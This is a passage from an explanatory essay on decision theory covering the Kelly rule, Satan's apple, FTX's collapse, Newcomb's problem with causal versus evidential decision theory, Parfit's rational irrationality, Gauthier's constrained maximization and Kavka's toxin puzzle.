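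Samuelson's second argument was about coherence. If we prefer whichever policy is more likely to finish ahead, our preferences can be circular. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. The first has a 3 on every side, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second beats the first two times in three, the third beats the second five times in nine, and the first beats the third two times in three. Someone who chose dice this way would be in the same position as the drinker with circular preferences.

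Thorp answers that the circle disappears if one policy *almost certainly* beats another. If A has a 99% chance of beating B, and B has a 99% chance of beating C, then A has at least a 98% chance of beating C. This works for short chains, though the possible error grows with each added comparison.

Thorp agreed with Samuelson on the main point. He recommended the Kelly rule to people who want their wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run, or to reach a distant target, such as a million dollars, in the shortest expected time. He thought many investors, but not all, had such goals. When the economist Harry Markowitz called investors who reject the rule for long periods absurd, Thorp described this as "unsubstantiated and unreasonable".

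Others think the case for the Kelly rule is stronger. *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives*, a 1999 paper, points out that Samuelson's counterexamples depend on events whose probability shrinks towards zero. It adds that people who follow a different utility function will almost surely end up with less utility, by their own measure, than if they had used the Kelly rule. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* goes further, arguing that growth over time should replace averages across possible outcomes, and that utility functions are arbitrary enough to excuse recklessness. But a player who goes all in already knows that the probable result is worse and has decided that the improbable one is worth it. To call that decision irrational, we need a reason to count improbable outcomes for less than their probability times their value, and the mathematics of growth doesn't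 provide one.

The Kelly rule doesn't protect everyone who follows it, either. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which players started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs of the Kelly rule, the median player finished with about $17,000, and 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 made no profit, and the unluckiest finished with $18. Players who staked half as much had a median of about $8,000, but only 46 made no profit.

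The player with $18 had bad luck, since the odds were exactly as stated. In practice people have to estimate the odds, and *Optimal Betting* (2025) warns that wrong estimates can lead them to bet too much and go broke. Suppose a player sees 530 heads in 1,000 tosses of Cowen's coin. The chance of at least that many is about 11%. A player who takes the chance of heads to be 53% will stake 6% each round, which is above the critical 4%, and will almost surely be ruined in the long run. This is an error if the player allowed sensibly for uncertainty and still got the odds wrong, but it is bad reasoning if the player ignored the possibility that 530 heads was partly luck.

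### Satan's apple

The endless double-or-nothing game has no best stopping point for a player who stakes everything every time. Each extra round raises the average payoff, but playing forever leaves the player with nothing. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case in which the same thing happens without chance.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She can eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. Most of all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much apple as possible. Satan asks her to consider the first piece. If she takes only finitely many others, adding this one gives her more apple and no penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So she is better off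 taking it whatever else she does. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument fails. She can take the first million and stop. There is no best plan, because she could always have taken one more, but there are many good ones. Arntzenius and colleagues explain that Satan's reasoning seems convincing because it works for finitely many choices. If there are finitely many outfits and one pair of trousers improves every one, the best outfit must include those trousers. That conclusion doesn't follow when there is no best outfit.

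Suppose that Eve decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She can't commit in advance and believes that no choice will affect her later ones. Each time, taking the piece is better than refusing it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece and be expelled. They compare her to a team of infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. The 37th adviser can't influence the others, so their best advice is to take piece 37.

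Their remedy is for Eve to bind herself, for example by making it impossible to take more than a million pieces. If she can't, they say, the situation punishes people like her "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

This conflicts with treating a sure loss as proof of bad reasoning. In another of their cases, a stranger called Ivan offers Bill Gates infinitely many bets on when a fair coin will first land tails. The first pays $3 if that is on toss one and costs $1 if the coin never lands tails. The second costs $4 on toss one and pays $9 on toss two. The third costs $10 on toss two and pays $21 on toss three, and the amounts keep growing in the same way. Every bet is favourable on average. The second, for instance, is worth ½ × (−4) + ¼ × 9, or 25 cents. But if Gates takes them all, he loses a dollar whatever happens. If tails first comes up on toss one, he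 wins $3 and loses $4, and if it first comes up on toss two, he wins $9 and loses $10.

Requiring utility to have an upper limit would prevent this, but Arntzenius and colleagues don't want to impose that requirement. They imagine a man called Methuselah who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if it offered enough extra years. His preferences seem coherent, and his utility has no upper limit. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude instead that arguments from sure loss have no force when there are infinitely many bets.

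Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind their defence, that a rule of choice isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. That principle could excuse many rules, since most foreseeable disasters are avoidable for someone who could have committed to a better plan. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* raises a different problem. Agents like Eve are open to money pumps although their preferences have no obvious defect. If they are rational, being open to a money pump isn't enough to show that someone's preferences are irrational.

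Committing to a limit helps Eve much more than it would help an all-in player in Cowen's game. If she limits herself to a million pieces, she is certain to stay in the Garden. An all-in player who commits to stopping after 100 rounds has an average result of 7.2 times the starting amount, but the chance of surviving is less than one in a hundred thousand trillion trillion. Stopping after one round would be far safer, but worse by the player's own standard. The player's problem is the goal of maximizing the average, which committing to a plan doesn't change.

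### The collapse of FTX

After FTX collapsed, many people treated it as Cowen's game played with real money. Project Syndicate's *The Strange Case of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, published during the trial in October 2023, described the alleged fraud as "a gamble that did not go his way". A jury then convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so he did not simply lose a fair bet.

The decision to start FTX may have been a reasonable gamble. Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he had given the company a 20% chance of being at all successful, and that nobody else there was so optimistic. Constantin notes that even cautious people would find a 20% chance of building a hugely profitable company attractive. If FTX had never found customers, we could have called that bad luck, provided the 20% was a sound estimate.

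His later conduct was quite different. FTX lent customers' money to Alameda Research, his trading firm, to rescue it, and *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* identifies this loan as the apparent trigger for the collapse. The customers had not agreed to bet their deposits. If Alameda had recovered and repaid everything, they would have lost nothing, but he would still have deceived them, just as Clifford's shipowner is guilty even if the ship arrives.

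Using other people's money also changes the calculation. Suppose a trader has $1 billion and secretly bets $8 billion of customers' deposits on a 40% chance of doubling it. The trader either gains $8 billion or loses $1 billion, for an average gain of $2.6 billion, so the bet would seem excellent to a trader who ignored the customers' losses. But the trader and customers together lose $1.6 billion on average. A utilitarian is supposed to count everyone's losses equally, so for a utilitarian, ignoring the customers' losses would be irrational as well as wrong.

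To judge Bankman-Fried's reasoning, we would need to know what chance he gave Alameda of recovering, what evidence he had for it, whether he counted the harm to customers if it failed, and how far he thought his risks were connected. Constantin mentions that FTX borrowed against its own digital token, so a fall in the token's price could bring down the whole business. Someone who treated such risks as separate would make the same mistake as a forecaster who assumes that polling errors in different states are unrelated. The jury's verdict establishes that he committed fraud, but it doesn't answer these questions or show that he acted on a calculation of expected value at all. Even *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, which holds that ideas about risk contributed, says that personality probably explains a lot of his decisions.

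In November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a notice to its interview saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example. Changing its mind only because he had lost would have been outcome bias. But the collapse also revealed what had happened to the customers' money, which was a good reason to think worse of him. The loss itself is much weaker evidence about whether it is rational to go all in. That policy almost always ends in ruin, as both its defenders and its critics expect, so one more ruin gives neither side a reason to change its mind.

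## Newcomb's problem, where one choice predictably earns less

People who argue about Cowen's game agree on what will probably happen to the all-in player but disagree about how much an improbable prize should count. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, both sides agree on all the figures and want as much money as possible, but they recommend opposite choices.

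A player faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. The player knows all of this except which prediction was made.

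The average returns are very different:

- One-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Two-boxers: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

One-boxers would still earn more on average if the predictor were much less accurate. If its accuracy is p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000, so one-boxers earn more whenever p is above 50.05%. At 51%, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000.

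The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change what is in the opaque box.

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains. Philosophers call this a *dominance* argument for two-boxing. It makes one-boxing look like the mistake of the bettor who bought both rain tickets, because a one-boxer is certain to give up $1,000. But a two-boxer can predict just as confidently that nearly every one-boxer will end up richer.

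### Causal and evidential decision theory

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Choosing one box is good news, because 99% of the people who do it find a million dollars. An evidential decision theorist weights the outcomes of each act by their probabilities given that act, which gives averages of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

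*Causal decision theory* is the rule that one should choose the act expected to cause the best results. The act can't affect what is in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability m that the box contains the million for both acts. One-boxing is then worth m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever m is.

A medical case makes the causal rule look better. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) uses a version from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which a woman named Susan enjoys smoking. She believes that smokers get cancer more often only because some people have a condition that tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smoking would be evidence that she has the condition, but quitting would deprive her of a pleasure without protecting her health. Most philosophers think she should smoke. Some defenders of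 evidential decision theory agree, arguing that her craving is already evidence of the condition and that she would learn nothing more about it by lighting a cigarette.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats a careful version of this taunt by the philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, which runs roughly as follows:

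1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. Therefore, one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. Therefore, causal decision theory commits people to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to follow a strategy that everyone knows will do better on average, even if causal decision theorists call it irrational.

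Neither bad luck nor error explains why a two-boxer leaves with only $1,000. That was by far the most likely result, and the two-boxer wasn't mistaken about the boxes or the predictor. So either two-boxers are irrational, or a rational person can end up predictably poorer for some other reason.

The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had concluded that if a good predictor "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded".

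Lewis hoped that one-boxers would also accept this moral, at least as a general possibility. If any theory of rationality could face a predictor who rewards its opponents, then being poorer in one such case wouldn't count against causal decision theory. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves a million for anyone it expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. But if the player believes this, making that choice is strong evidence that the million is there, so evidential decision theory no longer condemns it and the story contradicts itself. Lewis called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently deny that a rational choice could be known in advance to miss such a reward, and two-boxers can consistently assert it.

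### The envy test

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky objects to the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. He contrasts the predictor with a being who rewards people for listing their options in English and taking the last one alphabetically, but gives nothing to people who choose the same option for another reason. That being rewards a particular way of thinking, while Newcomb's predictor rewards everyone it expects to one-box, including a player who does so on the advice of a horoscope.

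Greene agrees that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality as such, but he doesn't think Lewis, Gibbard and Harper needed to claim that it does. He reads them as claiming only that the predictor rewards a choice that happens to be irrational. A two-boxer who makes this weaker claim still has to admit that rational people end up worse off.

Yudkowsky means to make that admission uncomfortable with his test of envy, by which people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone whose mere choice they envy. The philosopher James Joyce had already replied in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). In his version of the problem, a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill on Monday as you walk to the bank. The Friday before, he put a million dollars in your account if he expected you to refuse the bill. Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. Rachel can admit she wishes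 she were the sort of person who refuses, because such people find a million dollars in their accounts. But in Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Suppose Rachel made Irene's choice and nothing else changed. Her account is almost certainly empty, so refusing the bill would leave her with nothing. She envies Irene's choice together with Irene's bank balance.

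Yudkowsky answers that the balance depends only on the choice, so Rachel can't treat it as separate good luck. He advises, "Just do the act you envy". He compares two-boxers to people who jump off a cliff and then complain that those who didn't jump had an unfair advantage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because jumping causes the fall, whereas Rachel's decision on Monday doesn't cause what happened to her account on Friday.

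Yudkowsky also asks readers to imagine that the boxes might contain a serum that could save a sick daughter, and whether they would then spend an extra hour looking for an argument that made one-boxing seem reasonable. Many people would want to find one, and he thinks this suggests they have the wrong idea of what is reasonable. Joyce's Rachel could reply that the serum was either in the box or not before the hour began. Raising the stakes makes everyone care more about the opaque box, but it doesn't change either argument.

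### Unequal opportunities

Rachel and Irene disagree about whether they had the same opportunities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), illustrates the two-boxers' position with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but the million is there if an observer judged yesterday that the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box, and Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. They each play once a month, and Blue usually makes $1,000,000 while Green usually makes $1,000. Blue's higher earnings don't show that Blue makes better decisions, because Blue, unlike Green, gives up $1,000 every time by taking only one box.

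Suppose Newcomb's predictor relies on brain scans, and one-boxers tend to have some neural property that two-boxers lack. Wells argues that this property then explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's, because only people who have it get the chance to win a million.

In the 2021 blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of supporting causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of evidential decision theory choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group will eat better, but this is not evidence about who is right. Likewise, everyone in first class is rich and most people in economy are comparatively poor, but buying a first-class ticket does not make a person rich.

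A one-boxer can accept these judgments but deny that they apply to Newcomb's problem. Green knows the colour of his own eyes, so taking one box would give him no further reason to expect a million, and evidential decision theorists in his place would take both boxes too. Someone buying an airline ticket also knows roughly how much money they have. In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice is the best evidence about the contents of the box, and the predictor cares only about what that choice will be.

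Most people could agree that a fair comparison should hold fixed everything that the players' decisions make no difference to. If making a difference means causing something, we should hold the contents of the box fixed, and two-boxers do better by $1,000. If it means being evidence for something, the contents may vary with the choice, and one-boxers do better by $979,000. Neither side can use the comparison to refute the other without assuming its own account of making a difference. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, raises the same difficulty about which outcomes count as "available" to an agent.

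### Wealth and wealth creation

Two-boxers could accept the deadlock and say that rationality and riches are not connected. Few want to, because the point of playing is to make money. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a connection that a two-boxer could accept. The paper is a conversation between Erica, who one-boxed, and Chloe, who two-boxed, after they appear on a game show.

Chloe compares Erica to a rich heir. We judge whether an heir invests wisely by how much larger or smaller the fortune would have been if the heir had invested differently, not by its size. By this standard Chloe earned $1,000 and Erica lost $1,000, because Erica would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Chloe concludes that rational people create more wealth by their choices, even if they sometimes have less of it.

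Erica suggests counting how much each player's fortune grew during the game, which would credit her with the million. Chloe answers with Joyce's version, in which the million is put in the player's bank account before the player decides. Refusing the bill then adds nothing to the player's fortune, and taking it adds $1,000. The two games differ only in where the money is kept, and it would be strange if that changed who earned more.

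A game with two envelopes shows a drawback of Chloe's standard. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

| | Average winnings | What the other envelope would have paid | Average loss from not switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

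Chloe has to recommend X, because players who take it waste less of the money available to them. But they win half as much as players who take Y. Chloe accepts this and says that being rational can leave people poor.

Erica isn't persuaded. She agrees that leaving the $1,000 behind didn't cause the predictor to give her the million, but she thinks she deserves credit for the million because her choice was evidence that it was there. Chloe finds this hard to understand, and they leave the question open. The heir comparison clarifies the two-boxers' standard, but it can't settle which standard is correct, because one-boxers deny that the million was like an inheritance.

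### When evidential decision theorists end up poorer

If we judge theories by the money their followers make, we should also look at games in which evidential decision theorists do worse. Wells designed one in which everybody has the same opportunities. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a cheque for $6,000 in a box if it lands heads, or a bill for $4,000 if it lands tails. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, players gain $1,000 if they take it for free and lose $2,000 if they pay, so it seems obvious that nobody should pay.

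Wells then adds a predictor, who controls a light and guesses whether the player will pay. The light goes on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free. It stays off if the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the player to pay. In the other two cases, a coin toss decides whether the light goes on. The player can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

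Suppose the predictor is never wrong and an evidential decision theorist looks at the light. These are the average results, given the choice:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light is on | $3,000 gain | $2,667 gain |
| Light is off | $3,667 loss | $4,000 loss |

If the light is on, for example, paying would be evidence that the predictor expected payment, and when the predictor expects payment, the light can only be on if the box contains the cheque. So evidential decision theorists who look will pay for the box whatever they see. They foresee this and want to prevent it, so they pay $2,000 to avoid looking. They then take the box for free, but after the fee they lose an average of $1,000 a game. Causal decision theorists look at the light, take the box for free and gain an average of $1,000.

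The coin decided what was in the box, so evidential decision theorists can't blame their lower earnings on worse opportunities. They also fail Yudkowsky's test, because they envy only the causal decision theorists' choices. Wells considers the argument decisive and rejects evidential decision theory.

One possible defence is that evidential decision theorists would do equally well if they could bind themselves to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that causal decision theorists can't bind themselves either, and still make money. Ahmed objected in 2020 that the comparison is unfair because the two groups start out knowing different things about how they will choose later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, Ahmed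 can't use his own argument against two-boxers.

Weatherson also gives a game that avoids Ahmed's objection. The player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "up" or "down". A demon, who can't see the coin but has predicted the player's plan, then guesses heads or tails. The payoffs to the player are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
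| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, evidential decision theorists say "down", which is good news because it means they will almost certainly get 44. But the demon can then tell from their announcements how the coin landed, so it always guesses correctly, and they average 42. Players who follow Gallow's version of causal decision theory say "up" after tails as well. The demon learns nothing from their announcements, so it guesses at random, and they average 127.

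Weatherson denies that this proves Gallow right. The high average comes from the payoff of 400, which players can win only after heads, when both theories recommend "up". If we replaced 400 with 50, the followers of Gallow's theory would average 39.5 and the evidential decision theorists would again be ahead. Yet that payoff is irrelevant to anyone deciding what to say after tails. Weatherson concludes that for almost any two theories, someone can find a game that favors the first and another that favors the second. Evidential decision theorists therefore can't rely on average winnings in Newcomb's problem and ignore them elsewhere.

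Ahmed has a way to resist some of these examples, and Schwarz discusses it in connection with a bet on baseball. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the player whether it will win. A player who hears "win" would rather win $2 than $1, and a player who hears "lose" would rather lose $1 than $2, so evidential decision theorists always back the Red Sox. They lose an average of 70 cents a game, while causal decision theorists back the Yankees and gain an average of 70 cents.

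Ahmed says the evidential decision theorists don't do *foreseeably* worse, because backing the Red Sox has the better expected return given what they have just heard. Schwarz accepts that this is true in Ahmed's sense of "foreseeably". But Ahmed calculates what is foreseeable from the probabilities given each act, the same probabilities evidential decision theorists use to choose. If the argument about riches needs this definition, it assumes evidential decision theory, the theory it was supposed to support.

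### Testing acts or testing theories

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the player can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor has put a million dollars in the second box only if it expected the player to leave behind the $1,000 in the first. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take all the money they can see, so they usually find $1,000 and an empty box. People who would take only the second box whatever they saw usually find a million dollars in it, so they can raise the "why aren't you rich?" objection against both theories.

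Greene takes their side. He calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that the people who use it do well, and he proposes testing decision theories much as a pharmacist tests drugs. The tests are thought experiments, since we can work out what would happen from a problem's description. A pharmacist changes only the treatment and observes its effect, and Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which thing to change.

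Two-boxing earns $1,000 more if we change only the act and hold the prediction fixed. But if we change the theory that people use, the predictor notices the difference, and people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million. The result is the same in the transparent version. Susan should smoke on either test, because neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the condition.

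Greene tests theories because false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can all stop people from achieving their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were another obstacle. His tests therefore assume accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. They also exclude rewards and punishments for using a particular theory. If a demon kills everyone who uses causal decision theory, that doesn't count against the theory, just as it wouldn't count against a flu drug if somebody poisoned all the patients who took it.

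He finds none of the existing success-first theories fully satisfactory:

- David Gauthier's rule is to act on the plan that it would have been best to follow at some earlier time. But in Newcomb's problem one-boxing was the best plan before the prediction and two-boxing is the best plan after it, and the rule doesn't specify which time counts.
- Edward McClennen's rule is to carry out plans that one has actually resolved to follow. It doesn't help a player who hears about the predictor only after it has filled the boxes.
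- Christopher Meacham's rule is to act as one would have bound oneself to act before having any evidence. Someone with no evidence can't say whether the prediction has already happened. If the chance that it still lies ahead is below about one in 1,000, a commitment to one-boxing isn't worth the $1,000 it costs.

Greene's approach has a limit too. If the predictor made its prediction before the player was born, no theory the player adopts can affect it, so comparing theories would no longer favour one-boxing. We could still ask which kind of person it would have been best to create, but Greene says this is no longer a question about the person's rationality. His verdict therefore depends on when the prediction was made, even though the two cases might look the same to a player in front of the boxes.

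A causal decision theorist will also ask why a theory's success should justify every act it recommends. A drug can be the best treatment for most patients and still be wrong for someone with an allergy. In the transparent version, a player who can see the million knows that taking the other $1,000 won't make it disappear. Because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, a few players who follow a theory that always recommends one box will see that the box is empty, take it anyway and go home with nothing. Wells calls this behaviour insane. Greene can reply that their loss comes from a policy that works in 99% of cases, but a player with an empty box gets nothing from those cases.

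### The search for a neutral measure

To compare how much people win at "the same choice", we have to decide what makes two choices the same. Schwarz describes three answers. He would count only people who face the same facts outside their control, including the contents of the boxes. Ahmed would count people who have the same information when they choose. Supporters of *functional decision theory*, a recent rival to the causal and evidential theories, would also group together players who see different things in the boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, the results are:

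| What must be the same | Ordinary version | Transparent version |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the boxes | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| What the players know when they choose | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | Two-boxers ahead by $1,000 |
| Only the rules of the game | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 | One-boxers ahead by $979,000 |

Each row favours the people who would have chosen it. Schwarz admits he can't defend his own answer without assuming causal decision theory is right, but he thinks his opponents have the same problem.

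Clifton and DiGiovanni warn more generally that a measure of good performance can become an objective unrelated to what people ultimately want. A two-boxer could use this warning against the last row of the table, arguing that the player wants money and has no separate wish to belong to the group with the highest average. A one-boxer will answer that belonging to that group is how people get the money, so the original disagreement remains.

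The most recent attempt to find an objective measure comes from statistics. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that philosophers often call one theory better than another without defining good performance. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get everyone to follow the same decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give the population the highest average utility.

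In Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on how the predictor works. Suppose it uses brain scans that reveal how people make decisions. If the policy-maker turned everyone into evidential decision theorists, the predictor would expect them to one-box, and they would average about $990,000. They would average only about $11,000 if the policy-maker turned them into causal decision theorists instead.

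A predictor that used only age, sex and education might have an excellent record, because people of different ages and backgrounds happened to favour different theories. But the policy-maker's intervention wouldn't change its predictions. If it expected half the population to one-box, it would fill half the boxes whatever people had learned. A population of evidential decision theorists would then average $500,000, and a population of causal decision theorists $501,000.

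Sjölander derives a rule for cases in between. Suppose that switching from evidential to causal decision theory raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by Δ. Causal decision theory is the better policy if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual amounts, that threshold is 1,000/1,000,000, or a tenth of a percentage point, so evidential decision theory is the better policy if the predictor has even a slight ability to detect how people decide.

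This improves on comparing earnings, because two predictors with the same record can support opposite policies. But the policy-maker chooses before the predictor acts, and causal decision theorists already agree that anyone who can still influence the prediction should become a one-boxer. They can accept all of Sjölander's results and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

Sjölander considers measuring the average result of each act instead, which would favour two-boxing, but rejects this because it ranks acts rather than the theories that produce them. He challenges critics to offer their own objective measure for comparing decision theories. A causal decision theorist could propose holding the contents of the boxes fixed and counting the money each theory's followers receive. That measure is just as precise as Sjölander's, and under it two-boxers always earn $1,000 more.

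## Agents that change how they choose

In Newcomb's problem, people can gain by becoming one-boxers before the predictor acts. When people can change how they choose, we can assess the decision to change, the disposition they acquire, and what it later leads them to do.

### The robber and the drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case in which these seem to deserve different verdicts. A man keeps gold in a safe, and a robber orders him to open it. The man has called the police, but they will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive, and the robber will start shooting the man's children in five. Even if the man opens the safe, the robber might kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he is serious.

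The man remembers a book on conflict by the economist Thomas Schelling and drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says he is in agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is less likely to write down the licence number of the robber's car, so the robber's best option is to leave.

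Suppose the man thinks his family has a 70% chance of dying if he stays sane and a 10% chance if he takes the drug, including the risk that he harms them himself. Taking the drug is clearly the better choice. Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality would agree, but that what the man does while drugged is still very irrational. He calls this "rational irrationality".

Parfit uses the case to argue against the principle that it can't be irrational to act on a motive if it was rational to acquire it and would be irrational to get rid of it. It would be irrational for the man to sober up while the robber is in the house. His motives therefore meet both conditions, but his acts are still irrational.

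The same thing can happen without drugs. Parfit's Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes she should aim at her own happiness, so she considers this overwork irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. Kate concludes that her acts are irrational but she isn't, because it would be irrational to change the motives behind them. Parfit adds that if she could stop overworking by an effort of will, she would have to admit to being irrational in a very weak sense.

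### Gauthier's defence of the acts

David Gauthier rejects this split. As Parfit explains in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier holds that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect to do best by having it, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. He wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for the agent.

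Suppose two farmers agree to help each other harvest, one's crop in August and the other's in September. Helping costs $200 in work and saves the other farmer $500, so each gains $300 if both keep the agreement. The farmer who gets help in August would gain the full $500 by staying at home in September. But if the neighbour foresees this, they will make no agreement and neither will gain anything. *Rational Agent* (Darwall, 2022) describes Gauthier's conclusion that people who always maximise their own utility are likely to do worse, by their own standard, than people who keep mutually beneficial agreements. Gauthier argues that they should therefore adopt a rule of "constrained maximization", which requires them to keep such agreements.

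Parfit objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and cheat when nobody is looking. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, because others can sometimes see their real intentions. If neighbours detect a would-be cheat with probability q, the cheat averages (1 − q) × $500 per harvest. An honest farmer whom everyone recognises as honest gets $300, so honesty pays better if q is above 40%.

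This is a good argument for becoming trustworthy. To show that it doesn't make every resulting act rational, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to explode a bomb to enslave the other. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. This is a sensible precaution, but in a momentary lapse the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die.

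Gauthier later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made their life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that ignoring threats had already saved the victim's life. Acquiring the disposition would then have benefited the victim overall, so on Gauthier's revised view the victim should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

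Gauthier could avoid this by requiring the disposition to be making one's life go better *now*. The islander could then hand over the coconut, but the farmer could also stay at home in September. By then the neighbour has already done the work, and being trustworthy brings the farmer nothing more unless he has a new agreement to negotiate. So the version of Gauthier's view that has the most sensible implications about the bomb no longer supports keeping every promise.

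Gauthier defended the drugged man's acts by pointing out that they help convince the robber that threats are useless. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them, and these acts have no good effects. It is very hard to believe that they are rational, but Gauthier still has to say they are, because they result from a state that it is good for the man to be in.

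Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence. A country might prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would be pointless and suicidal if the attack came anyway. David Lewis thought it could be rational to form the intention but not to carry it out. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. But as Parfit points out, the intention is what deters the enemy, and the acts that result from a useful disposition may be only unwelcome side effects. A patient can likewise take a medicine that causes nausea without approving of the nausea.

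### The toxin puzzle

The man in Parfit's story changes himself with a drug. Gregory Kavka, in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), asks whether someone could make a similar change just by deciding to. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. The money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before you would have to drink the toxin, and you can keep the money even if you then change your mind.

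You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know that once the money arrives, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink, and the scanner will detect this.

One solution would be to give yourself another reason to drink, for example by signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. The billionaire's contract forbids this, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the relevant facts. Such changes might be easier for computers, and Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 essay that a self-modifying program that expected to face Newcomb's problem would commit itself in advance to taking one box.

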